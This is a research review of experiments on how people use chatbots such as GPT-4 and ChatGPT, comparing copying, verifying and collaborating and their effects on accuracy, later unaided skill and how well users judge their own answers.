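The main evidence that active users are more accurate during a task comes from an experiment with 244 management consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Steven Randazzo and colleagues describe it in a December 2025 working paper, "Cyborgs, Centaurs and Self-Automators". All the consultants used GPT-4 on the same business problem. They had to decide which brand to recommend and write a persuasive memo to the chief executive.

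The researchers analysed nearly 5,000 exchanges between the consultants and GPT-4. Four of the researchers describe three groups in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026).

| Group | Share | How they worked | Closest pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborgs | 60% | Went back and forth with GPT-4 at every step, often questioning its output | Collaborating |
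| Centaurs | 14% | Did the analysis themselves and asked GPT-4 for specific help | Verifying, loosely |
| Self-automators | 27% | Gave GPT-4 the data and accepted its output with few or no changes | Copying |

The centaurs were the most accurate at picking the right brand. One of them asked GPT-4 how to calculate a market's growth rate from 2013 to 2017, then did the calculation in Excel, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*. Among the self-automators, 44 percent accepted GPT-4's output unchanged.

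This result supports people doing the analysis themselves. It doesn't show that long conversations help, because the cyborgs talked to GPT-4 throughout and were still less accurate than the centaurs. Candelon and colleagues don't say that the cyborgs were more accurate than the self-automators, so there is no evidence here that collaborating beat copying on accuracy. The cyborgs' memos were more persuasive than the self-automators', though, and about as persuasive as the centaurs', according to MIT Sloan.

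Some cyborg consultants went wrong when they asked GPT-4 to check its own work, and its confident defence of a wrong answer convinced them. Even having an independent answer to check against doesn't guarantee accuracy, since Milo had one and gave it up.

Candelon and colleagues rank the groups without giving percentages, so the centaurs' lead could be large or small. Only about 34 consultants were centaurs, and nobody had assigned them to work that way. A consultant good at this kind of analysis would have had less reason to hand it to the chatbot, and might have picked the right brand with any method.

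### When the chatbot's answers are reliable

Keeping the analysis can improve accuracy only if the chatbot makes mistakes. Li and colleagues largely removed that possibility from their Othello puzzles by giving GPT-5.5 the best next move each time. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. The player with more discs at the end wins.

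Players who asked for solutions more often finished the assisted puzzle with more discs. The correlation was +0.375, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Thinking aloud had practically no relationship with the number of discs (−0.05). Players could get the best move on request, so their own reasoning did not improve their scores.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a similar result for essays. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They let about half the students, chosen at random, use AI and gave them a ChatGPT account.

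A research assistant then read the chat logs and sorted the students who had used AI into three groups. "Augmentation" users had worked with the chatbot, mostly by asking it to explain concepts. "Automation" users had let it do the work, and "mixed" users had done both. Graders rated the automation users' essays 1.50 standard deviations higher than essays by students without AI, and the mixed users' essays 0.89 higher. The augmentation users' essays were only 0.09 higher, a difference that could easily be chance.

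Both results fit the view that copying helps when the chatbot is better than the user, although an essay rating measures something different from a count of right answers.

### Fractions without the chatbot

After the task, the order usually reverses. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first two, people solved fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6, and a randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 each problem and its solution beforehand, so a person could type "answer?" and get the right result.

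After 11 or 12 problems, the chatbot disappeared without warning and everyone solved three more problems alone. The third experiment followed the same procedure with reading comprehension. The sessions lasted about 13 to 15 minutes, including the final problems.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after having GPT-5 | Solved alone, never had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% |
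| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% |

The first result exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues left out anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with GPT-5 could solve that many without knowing any fractions. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people without a chatbot and only 6 of the 191 with one. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone before the chatbot appeared and removed similar shares of both groups. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

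People who had used the chatbot also skipped more of the final problems, although the difference in the second experiment could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that people gave up more easily. Pay didn't depend on the answers, so someone who wanted to finish quickly had no reason to try.

At the end of the second experiment, people who had GPT-5 said how they had mainly used it.

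| Group | People | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Reported not using it | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Never had it | 277 | 77% | 7% |

The people who asked for hints solved 11 percentage points more of the problems than those who asked for answers. The two groups had done about equally well on three easy problems at the start, so the gap doesn't simply reflect how good they were at basic fractions.

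However, people who asked for hints did no better than people who never had a chatbot. Asking for hints may have prevented the loss, but there's no sign it taught them more. The people without a chatbot also had good conditions for learning, because they saw the correct solution whenever they got a problem wrong.

The 37 people who had GPT-5 but reported not using it solved 12 percentage points more of the problems than the people who never had it. Hardly any of the 37 had sent it a message, and the two groups had worked in nearly the same way, so the difference probably comes from who chose to ignore the chatbot. This is a reason for caution, because a gap as large as the one between hints and answers can arise without any help or harm from the chatbot.

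Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the chatbot, so they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it grows with regular use.

### Programmers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two coding tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, also had a chatbot based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution to both tasks.

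Everyone then took a quiz without AI, with questions about concepts, reading code and finding bugs. Programmers who had been given the chatbot averaged 50 percent, and those who hadn't averaged 67 percent, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The programmers with the chatbot finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

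Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without a chatbot learned more because they had to fix their own mistakes. The typical programmer in that group ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with a chatbot. The gap in quiz scores was also largest on the questions about finding bugs.

The researchers watched screen recordings of the sessions and sorted the programmers who had the chatbot into six patterns.

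| Pattern | What they did | People | Quiz score | Minutes on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the chatbot write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Hybrid code and explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| AI delegation | Had the chatbot write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
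| Progressive AI reliance | Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Iterative AI debugging | Repeatedly asked the chatbot to check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the first three patterns averaged about 69 percent, and the 12 in the last three averaged about 33 percent. As with the fractions, the more active users did about as well as people without a chatbot, and the less active users accounted for most of the loss.

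The differences between individual patterns are much less certain. The highest score, 86 percent, is the average of two people's scores. Anthropic says the analysis doesn't establish a causal link between the patterns and learning.

Still, two details help narrow down what "active" might mean. The two people with the highest average began much like the delegators, by having the chatbot write the code, but they then asked questions about it. Typing the chatbot's code out by hand made no notable difference compared with pasting it, so extra effort had to go into understanding the code to help.

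The lowest scores came from people who sent many messages, between five and 15 each. Much of what they did resembles verifying, since they wrote code and asked the chatbot whether it was right. But they also relied on the chatbot to find and fix the problem, and finding bugs was one of the skills the quiz tested. Checking work with a chatbot may improve the work without improving the person's own ability to check it.

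### Othello without the assistant

After the assisted Othello puzzle, Li and colleagues had the same 111 players solve two similar puzzles alone. Players who had stated their own reasoning more often in the chat tended to win more discs on these puzzles (a correlation of +0.36), while those who had asked for solutions more often tended to win fewer (−0.22). Both correlations are modest, so many players did not fit the pattern.

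Asking for solutions was thus associated with more discs during the assisted puzzle and fewer afterwards. The player who wrote "where?!" and then "now?" four times, whom Li and colleagues call P1, is a clear example. The conversation took 68 seconds, and P1 narrowly won with 33 of the 64 discs. On the next two puzzles, P1 averaged 24 discs, compared with a median of 28.5. P1 noticed the decline, rating their own success 6 out of 7 with the assistant but 1 out of 7 at the end.

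P4 had the opposite experience, never asking for a move but asking about general principles, such as whether edge squares are usually better than middle ones. P4 lost the assisted puzzle badly, with 19 discs, then averaged 36 alone, which tied for the highest score in the study. P4 still complained that the assistant was "not helpful", because it hadn't clearly recommended moves.

A third player, P2, did well both times, with 41 discs and then an average of 36. P2 proposed a move and explained that White could not take the corner next. The assistant pointed out that White could take it along a diagonal, and P2 replied, "I didn't realize diagonal counts". If P2 had just asked for the best move, the misunderstanding might never have come up.

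Li and colleagues picked these players because they were extreme cases. Overall, players who had used the assistant averaged only 0.25 discs more on the later, unaided puzzles than a separate group of 100 people who never had it. Only the players who had stated their reasoning in at least 40 percent of their messages clearly differed from those 100 people, winning about 1.8 more discs per puzzle.

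In Othello, active use was associated with better play than having no chatbot. The active users may simply have been paying more attention to the board. Li and colleagues checked three measures of skill from before the assistant became available, and these didn't explain the result. But those measures barely predicted how well people played without AI, so they may have missed real differences in ability.

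Li and colleagues also found that, among messages that stated some reasoning, those that proposed a move and asked whether it was good were much more likely to get the best move in reply. Messages that asked why something had happened on the board were much less likely to get it. A person who verifies each move may therefore receive nearly as many ready-made answers as a person who asks for them. The researchers found no evidence that asking the assistant to verify a move, by itself, predicted later performance.

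### A test one week later

In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, unlike the fraction and programming experiments, access to a chatbot improved unaided performance. After 35 minutes of study, students took a five-question test without AI. Those who had been free to use AI while studying scored 0.28 standard deviations higher, a gain of 7.2 percentage points, or about a third of a question. The effect was 0.27 standard deviations when Fan (2026) cited the experiment in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*.

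Part of that gain may come from cheating. Students with access to AI were more likely to admit breaking the rules on this test, and leaving out everyone who admitted it cuts the gain to 0.15. A week later, the students returned for a ten-question test and another essay, and nobody broke the rules. The gain on that test was 0.21, small enough that chance can't be ruled out.

This table compares each type of user with the students who had no access to AI. The differences are in standard deviations, and all three outcomes measure unaided performance.

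| Type of use | Share of AI users | Test straight afterwards | Test a week later | Essay a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 61% | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.23 |
| Mixed | 27% | +0.58 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| Automation | 9% | +0.29 | −0.24 | −0.14 |

According to Fan's summary, the experiment's gains were concentrated among students who asked for explanations. The first test doesn't support this very well, because students who let the chatbot do the work (the automation group) gained almost as much as those who worked with it. The groups only diverge a week later, when the automation group's advantage has disappeared. That group was also very small. About half of the 211 students had access, roughly two thirds of those used the ChatGPT account, and probably only six or seven of them were in the automation group.

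The mixed users had the highest point estimates on all three measures, even though they let the chatbot do some of the work. They resemble the programmers who had code written for them and then asked about it. In Connect Four, the other game that Li and colleagues studied, the better players also asked for solutions, but they were more likely to add their own reasoning to the request. So active use doesn't seem to require refusing ready-made answers.

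Time is one likely reason that access helped these students but hurt the people solving fractions and the programmers. Students with and without AI both spent about 33 minutes on the essay task, but those with AI spent a smaller share of it writing and a larger share reading and searching. The programmers were told to work as fast as possible, and the people solving fractions could move on as soon as they had an answer. A chatbot that saves people effort can help them learn only if they put that effort into the same subject.

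The groups also differed in what they had to learn. The essay students had to remember and explain facts about a topic, and a chatbot can help with that by presenting the facts clearly. The other two groups needed to carry out a procedure themselves, and they didn't practise the steps the chatbot took for them.

### More messages and lower exam scores

Chen and colleagues studied a longer period than any of these sessions, following 153 students at Carnegie Mellon University through part of a course on writing mathematical proofs. The students could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o and an AI feedback tool that commented on a proof only after the student had submitted an attempt.

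The researchers randomly gave about half the students access to both tools after the first exam and the rest access after the second. Between the exams, students with access scored about 2.6 points higher on homework. That gain didn't carry over to the second exam, which everyone took without AI. Students who'd had access scored about 2.5 points lower on it after the researchers adjusted for the first exam, though that difference could be due to chance.

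Once all the students had access, they chose how much to use each tool. Among students with the same second exam score and the same confidence in their ability, those who sent 100 more messages to the chatbot scored about three points lower on the third exam, on average. Students who made more requests to the feedback tool scored slightly higher, but that could also be chance.

The number of messages doesn't show whether a student was asking for explanations or pressing for the answer, so this result would count against active use only if active use meant having long conversations. Students with less confidence also sent many more messages. The comparison adjusts for confidence measured after the first exam, but a student who fell behind later might have sent more messages because they were struggling.

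Chen and colleagues warn that the wording of a request may not show its purpose. One student who usually solved the homework first had asked the chatbot about a bonus problem from the previous week because they still didn't understand it. Another student could send the same request to avoid doing this week's homework, and a label based on the first message wouldn't distinguish the two.

Students may also do something different from what they say they'll do. One asked the chatbot to solve a problem and added, "I'm going to try to make sense of your solution". When the chatbot suggested checking whether its formula worked, the student wrote, "Could you do the next step". The formula was wrong, and the check could have revealed the error.

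Another student did much of what advocates of active use recommend, but got poor help. The problem asked how many five-card hands contain exactly two jacks. The student chose two of the four jacks, then three different ranks from the remaining 12, then a suit for each of those three cards. This gives 84,480 hands instead of the correct 103,776 because it leaves out hands in which some of the other three cards share a rank. The student already had the accepted answer and wanted to know what was wrong with the method. The chatbot replied that the method counted too many hands, when it counted too few.

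### What researchers assigned and what people chose

In four of these studies, researchers randomly assigned access to a chatbot, so they can attribute the average difference in later performance to that access. Randomly assigning access doesn't show that active use caused the differences between active users and others.

| Study | Effect of random access on unaided scores | Differences by self-chosen use |
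|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Lower | Higher scores after hints than after answers |
| Shen and Tamkin | Lower | Higher scores after asking for explanations |
| Contractor and Reyes | Higher | Little difference at first between augmentation and automation; higher a week later for augmentation |
| Chen and colleagues | No clear difference | Lower scores after more messages |

The randomised comparisons give mixed results on whether a chatbot helps or harms. In the comparisons by type of use, people who asked for explanations or hints mostly did better. The type of use may explain the mixed results, but people who ask for explanations could also be more interested in learning, and would then do better later however they used the chatbot.

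Researchers can influence how people use a chatbot without dictating it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles, and the researchers randomly varied how much it cost to ask an AI system for help. People with cheap help asked for more of it. Between the first and last rounds, their scores rose by 1.32 points, compared with 1.66 for people with expensive help and 1.95 for people with none. This order is consistent with the idea that relying on help slows learning, but even the difference between cheap help and none would arise by chance almost one time in ten.

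Contractor and Reyes list six experiments that steered randomly chosen learners towards more active use, for instance with a tutor that withheld answers or with written advice. Test scores rose in four of them. This is stronger evidence than comparing learners who chose for themselves how to use the chatbot, though the experiments still measure the effect of the tutor or the advice rather than of active use itself. Fan points out that how a system offers help doesn't determine how much a person thinks. Someone can read a series of hints passively or check every line of a complete solution.

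## Whether users can tell a right answer from a wrong one

Checking every line of a chatbot's solution improves people's scores only if they recognise the wrong lines. The three views of copying differ on how often people do. If people spot most mistakes once they stop to think, they lose accuracy by copying. If they doubt right answers almost as readily as wrong ones, they do better by copying from a chatbot that is more accurate than they are. Active use may still teach them something in that case, but it won't raise their score on the task.

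Users whose doubts are better than guesswork may still score lower than the chatbot would alone. In the earlier example, Milo overrode the chatbot's wrong answers at three times the rate of its right ones, but scored one point lower than the chatbot.

### Confidence on the law school test

In the first study by Fernandes and colleagues, people using ChatGPT rated their confidence at an average of 82.5 out of 100 when their answers were right and 77.0 when they were wrong. On average, they were nearly as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones, though the difference is too consistent across people to be due to chance.

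The mean AUC was 0.62, not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. For 36 of the 246 participants, it was 0.5 or lower, so their confidence was unrelated to whether they were right or tended to be higher when they were wrong. Each AUC was based on only 20 answers, so some of the 36 may have scored this low by chance.

A rough calculation shows what 0.62 means for someone who wants to check. Suppose Dana copies all of ChatGPT's answers on this test, about 13.65 right and 6.35 wrong, then goes back to the ones she feels least sure about. Suppose also that her certainty ratings for right and wrong answers form two bell curves of the same width. If she goes back far enough to reopen a tenth of the right answers, she will also reopen about a fifth of the wrong ones, which makes about 1.4 right answers and 1.3 wrong ones. If she changed them all, she would lose slightly more right answers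 than she gained, even if she corrected every wrong one.

If she reopened half as many right answers, a slim majority of the answers she reopened would be wrong, but she would have to fix nearly all the wrong ones to gain anything.

This may understate how useful checking is. Dana doesn't have to change every answer she reopens, and she may learn more from a second look than from her first feeling. Participants also rated their final answers, after they had rejected any replies they didn't believe. Their doubts about ChatGPT's first reply may have been right more often than the doubts they still had at the end.

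Higher scorers were no better than lower scorers at telling right answers from wrong ones; the correlation between score and AUC was only 0.03. Fernandes and colleagues do not report AUC separately for people who copied, verified and collaborated, so it is unclear whether the verifiers' doubts were more accurate than the copiers'.

### The same overestimation without a chatbot

The second study had a better comparison group. Fernandes and colleagues recruited 500 people, gave half of them ChatGPT and had the other half solve the same 20 problems alone. They promised an extra 50 pence to anyone whose estimated score came close to their actual score, but in the end they paid it to everyone. After exclusions, 452 people remained.

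| | With ChatGPT | Without ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| People | 245 | 207 |
| Actual score | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Estimated score | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimation | 3.82 | 3.91 |
| Confidence in right answers | 86.0 | 77.6 |
| Confidence in wrong answers | 82.6 | 73.0 |
| AUC | 0.62 | 0.61 |

People overestimated their scores by about the same amount with or without the chatbot. ChatGPT raised scores by about 3.6 points and people's estimates of their scores by about 3.5, so on average people allowed for its help almost exactly.

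This weakens the claim that using a chatbot makes people overestimate themselves. The claim rests mainly on the first study, whose unaided group was a sample that Jansen and colleagues had already tested. That group overestimated by only 1.4 points, but it came from a different website than the chatbot group and was paid differently. The second study's two groups matched on both website and pay.

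The confidence ratings are consistent with this. If the slider ratings are treated as percentages, chatbot users were overconfident by about 18 points and the unaided group by about 27. These figures are only a rough guide, because the slider ran from "unsure" to "certain" and participants weren't asked for a probability.

The second study also has weaknesses. The researchers excluded 43 people from the unaided group but only five from the chatbot group, mostly for finishing too quickly. People who rush through a test alone are probably guessing, so these exclusions may have raised the unaided scores. The maximum score of 20 also limits how far people can overestimate. A person with 13 right answers can overestimate by at most seven, while a person with ten can overestimate by ten, so equal gaps may hide greater optimism among the chatbot users. The unaided scores are also slightly inconsistent.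 The reported average is 9.71, but the averages for people with and without LSAT experience imply about 9.5. With an average of 9.5, the unaided group's overestimate is 4.1 points.

The AUCs were almost identical, so there is no sign that ChatGPT made people worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. It didn't make them better either, although they could ask it to explain any option. This may be because the test's wrong options have to look plausible.

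The promise of pay did not visibly help. People with ChatGPT overestimated by 3.5 points in the first study, without the promise, and by 3.8 in the second, with it. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people did better with pay, but they were also given immediate feedback along with it, which nobody taking the law school test got.

### People who say they know a lot about AI

People who understand chatbots might be better at judging the results. Fernandes and colleagues gave the ChatGPT users a 31-item questionnaire to rate their own technical understanding of AI, ability to appraise it critically and practical skill with it.

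People who rated their technical understanding higher overestimated their scores more, with a correlation of 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second. They were also more confident in their answers, but their actual scores were no higher. In the second study, their confidence was a less accurate guide to which of their answers were right (a correlation of −0.21). The first study found a weaker correlation in the same direction, which could be due to chance.

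These effects are small. A correlation of 0.21 accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in overestimation between people. The questionnaire also measures what people think they know, and someone who rates themselves generously on it may also overestimate their test score, with or without a chatbot. The unaided group could have helped test this explanation, because knowledge of chatbots can't affect a test taken without one, but the researchers did not give that group the questionnaire.

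### The Dunning–Kruger effect

The Dunning–Kruger effect is the finding that people who do badly on a test overestimate themselves the most, while people who do well judge themselves more accurately or underestimate themselves. Kruger and Dunning proposed that this happens because recognising a right answer takes the same skills as finding one. If they are right, the people who most need a chatbot's help are also the worst at checking its answers.

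At first sight, the ChatGPT users in the first study show the usual pattern, except that no group underestimated itself:

| Actual score | People | Average estimate | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 or less (average 10.8) | 110 | 15.3 | 4.5 |
| 14 | 59 | 17.4 | 3.4 |
| 15 | 55 | 17.4 | 2.4 |
| 16 | 22 | 17.7 | 1.7 |

But luck can produce such a table. Someone who would normally score 13 might score 11 on a bad day. A guess of 15 then looks four points too high instead of two. The lowest-scoring group contains many people who were unlucky, and the highest-scoring group contains many who were lucky.

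Fernandes and colleagues therefore fitted a Bayesian model, which starts from broad assumptions about some unknown quantities and uses the data to narrow them down. It has three parts:

- **Skill (θ)** belongs to each person. The model turns it into a chance of getting any one question right. The actual score is then like 20 tosses of a weighted coin, so it can come out higher or lower than the person's skill would suggest.
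- **Bias (b)** belongs to the whole group. The model adds it to everyone's skill to get the skill they think they have, so a positive bias means that people see themselves as better than they are.
- **Noise (σ)** also belongs to the whole group. The model divides the sum of skill and bias by it. A value of 1 changes nothing. A higher value pulls everyone's estimate towards half the questions, so weak and strong people give more similar estimates than they should.

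In symbols, with Φ standing for the function that turns any number into a proportion between 0 and 1 according to the normal curve:

chance of a right answer = Φ(θ)

chance of a right answer, as the person sees it = Φ((θ + b) / σ)

The model also treats an estimate of 20 as "20 or more", since nobody could guess higher. Under this model, a Dunning–Kruger effect requires a bias above 0 and noise above 1.

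| Group | Bias | Noise | 95% range for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with ChatGPT | 0.45 | 1.01 | 0.84 to 1.19 |
| Earlier sample, unaided | 0.23 | 1.78 | 1.69 to 1.88 |
| Second study, with ChatGPT | 0.63 | 1.13 | 0.93 to 1.36 |
| Second study, unaided | 0.75 | 1.53 | 1.18 to 1.96 |

Putting the first two rows into the formula shows how the noise affects people's estimates of their own scores. An unaided person whose skill is worth 6 right answers would expect to get 8.7, and one whose skill is worth 16 would expect 14.5. The weaker person overestimates and the stronger one underestimates, which is the Dunning–Kruger effect. With ChatGPT, the same two people would expect 9.4 and 18.0, so both overestimate.

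Fernandes and colleagues conclude that the effect disappears when people use AI. The first study supports this more clearly than the second, where the two ranges for noise overlap.

Its disappearance doesn't mean that weak reasoners became good judges of their work. With ChatGPT, a person's "skill" in the model mostly reflects the chatbot's answers, and nobody scored more than 16, so there was much less difference between people to notice. Estimated and actual scores still correlated at only 0.32. Fernandes and colleagues say that AI may have made people equally skilled but left them unaware of how well they had done.

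Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, disputes a popular reading of such findings, that AI amplifies the Dunning–Kruger effect. He argues that the law school test suggests the opposite, because the difference in overestimation between weak and strong performers shrank. He proposes the term "metacognitive decoupling" instead. In his account, people judge themselves by the quality of what they produce with the tool, which improves much faster than their understanding or their ability to judge that work. Two people with very different abilities can then hand in similar work and feel similarly sure of it.

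Koch is right about the slope, but his wider account synthesizes existing research without adding data. The law school studies didn't measure understanding, so they can't test all of his account. He also says that the gap between estimated and actual scores widens with AI, but the results from the second study's unaided group don't support this.

### When the AI shows its own doubts

People might be better at judging which answers to doubt if the chatbot pointed out where it might be wrong, because its prose is a poor guide. Koch reviews an experiment in which Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. He also reviews an experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgments moved towards the confidence an AI system expressed, and stayed there after they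 no longer had the system.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) tested what happens when an AI's stated confidence is informative. In each of 100 rounds, their 110 participants watched a three-second animation of falling dots in four colours, then said which colour was the most common and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI system's answer and its confidence rating from 0 to 100, and could change their minds before learning the correct answer. The AI system was not a chatbot, and the researchers set both its accuracy and how well its confidence tracked its errors.

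Each participant worked with one of five versions. The AUC here describes the AI's confidence, not the person's. The last column gives the result of Li and Steyvers's formula for an ideal user who, working alone, would be right 55 percent of the time, the participants' average.

| AI's accuracy | AUC of the AI's confidence | People's accuracy after advice | Ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
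| 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The ideal user knows how often the AI is right at each level of stated confidence. She accepts its answer when that chance is at least as high as her own chance of being right, and otherwise keeps her answer. Her accuracy is

c·(1 − x) + u·[c·x + (1 − c)·y]

where c is the AI's accuracy, u is her own accuracy, x is the share of the AI's right answers that she sets aside and y is the share of its wrong answers that she sets aside. With an AUC of 0.76, she sets aside 17 percent of the right answers and 51 percent of the wrong ones. With 0.99, she sets aside 4 and 93 percent.

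Real people got most of the available gain. Across the first four versions, their final accuracy rose from 67 to 78 percent, although the AI was right equally often in each. The fifth version was right only 55 percent of the time, no more often than participants working alone, yet people did as well with it as with the best of the others. With this version they did slightly better than the ideal user, probably because the formula assumes the same confidence on every round, while real people know that some of their answers are better than others.

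So people can make good use of an AI system's uncertainty, at least when it is shown as a number and they see the correct answer immediately afterwards. Chatbot users rarely get either. Li and Steyvers also compared language models on multiple-choice tests and found that the models varied widely in how well the probabilities they assigned to their answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

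Their formula also supports copying when the user could otherwise only guess. She should accept the AI's answer however low its confidence, so knowing the confidence level makes no difference to her score. Knowing it helps only someone with a better option, such as solving the problem herself or asking someone else.

### Believing an answer and being able to prove it

A person may think an answer is right but know they couldn't show why. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, asked about these two judgments separately. They surveyed students and staff at a German technical university three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 people taking part. Each survey contained the same four mathematics problems, and participants could use ChatGPT.

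By the "verification bottleneck", Hümmer and colleagues mean that producing a solution is no longer the hardest step in solving a problem with AI, and checking it is. The figures from the third survey illustrate the idea:

| Problem | Thought their answer was right | Thought they could prove it | Were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of 150 | 100% | 91% | 95% |
| Identifying a right-angled triangle | 94% | 81% | 81% |
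| A probability with two draws | 88% | 71% | 67% |
| Maximising profit under constraints | 94% | 80% | 48% |

On the first three problems, the share of people who thought they could prove their answer was close to the share who were right. On the hardest problem, people were far too confident both that they were right and that they could prove it. Asking oneself "could I prove this?" may be a better check than asking "is this right?", but it seems to fail on the problems where people most need it. Nobody tested whether people could actually prove their answers.

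The size of the gap on the last problem is uncertain. One table in the paper gives the share of right answers as 13 percent, but the paper's own count is 11 out of 23, or 48 percent. That share includes everyone who answered the problem, but some questions were optional, and only 16 people said whether they thought they were right. Of those 16, 15 (94 percent) thought they were. At least four of the 15 must have been wrong, because only 11 people answered correctly. If all 11 were among the 16, the gap would be 25 percentage points instead of 46.

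Over the three surveys, the share of people who asked ChatGPT about the hardest problem rose from 41 to 64 percent. The share who thought they had it right rose from 64 to 94 percent, while the share who did have it right stayed around half. This would fit the chatbot making people more confident without making them more accurate. However, the first confidence figure comes from only 11 people, so the rise could be chance, and each survey had different participants.

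Hümmer and colleagues call the research a pilot and say that it can't establish causes. They had no group without AI and don't compare the accuracy of people who used ChatGPT with that of people who didn't. The second law school study shows that people can be just as overconfident without AI.

### Feedback on how people use the chatbot

If people judge their work badly, showing them how they have been using the chatbot might help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 704 people in the United Kingdom in August 2026. Everyone practised ten fraction problems, saw the correct solution after each one and then took a six-question test without AI. Four of the five groups had an assistant that gave hints by default and the full answer on request.

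After each practice problem, people in the feedback group read a short note written by a language model. It described what they had asked the assistant for and what that meant for their practice, then suggested something to notice about their own understanding, but didn't tell them to ask for less help. Another group earned ten points for a right answer after hints or no help, five after a partial result and one after the full answer. A fourth group had both the notes and the points.

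| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Right answers on the unaided test | Underestimation, out of 6 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 65% | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Assistant and feedback | 13% | 67% | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Assistant and points | 15% | 58% | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Assistant, feedback and points | 10% | 64% | 0.55 | 0.72 |

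The two groups with feedback asked for full answers on about 5 percentage points fewer of the problems than the two groups that had the assistant without feedback. They also scored about 5 percentage points higher on the test, or roughly a third of a question. Maier and colleagues count this as an improvement because they had predicted a gain and tested only for one. In a test for a change in either direction, the result would have narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The gain only brought people back to the level of those who had practised without an assistant. The points made people use the assistant less but had no clear effect on test scores.

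Feedback seems to have worked mainly by making people less likely to keep asking for full answers. People who had just asked for one did so again on the next problem 70 percent of the time without feedback and 56 percent of the time with it.

It didn't detectably improve people's judgment of their own work. The differences between groups in the last two columns could all be due to chance. The AUC is especially rough because it comes from six questions and excludes the 303 of 704 people who got all of them right or all of them wrong. So people can change how they use a chatbot without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

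All five groups underestimated their test scores, whereas participants in the law school test overestimated theirs. The five groups had just seen the correct solutions to ten similar problems, and they predicted their scores before the test, knowing that they would have no assistant. The law school participants never saw a correct answer and estimated their scores afterwards. People who have used a chatbot therefore do not always overestimate their scores. Regular feedback on whether their answers are right may help prevent overestimation, but the tasks differ in too many ways to be sure.

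The trial also provides little evidence about whether users can catch a chatbot's mistakes, because the researchers had tested the assistant beforehand to make sure its numbers were correct. People who asked it for the answer nearly always got a right one.

### Questions to answer before accepting

*Cognitive forcing functions* are aimed more directly at mistakes. They make people think before they can accept an AI system's output, for example by adding a compulsory question or a delay. Designers borrowed the idea from medicine and aviation. A doctor, for instance, might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one.

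Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared two such steps in a study of 214 people who used AI for writing tasks, such as analysing a long set of product reviews. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before people could judge the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, and another about how the result would change if one of the plan's main steps were different. A third group answered both sets, and a fourth answered neither.

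The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the task feel more demanding. Adding the second set brought no clear benefit and may have done harm. Perhaps an assumption is easier to check than an imagined change because the reader can compare it with the task. For example, if the plan assumes that every review is about the current model of the product, the dates of the reviews may show otherwise.

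Under the break-even rule, reducing overreliance doesn't necessarily improve accuracy, because the questions may also make people reject good drafts. The result also may not apply to problems with one right answer, because judging whether a draft is ready is less clear-cut than marking a test answer.

Participants thought the questions about changing a step were more helpful, but the questions about assumptions worked better. Earlier research reviewed by Ghosh and colleagues similarly found that people often disliked the measures that reduced overreliance the most. A company that chose its safeguards based on users' preferences could therefore end up with less effective ones.

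## Whether the pattern of use causes the result or reflects the user

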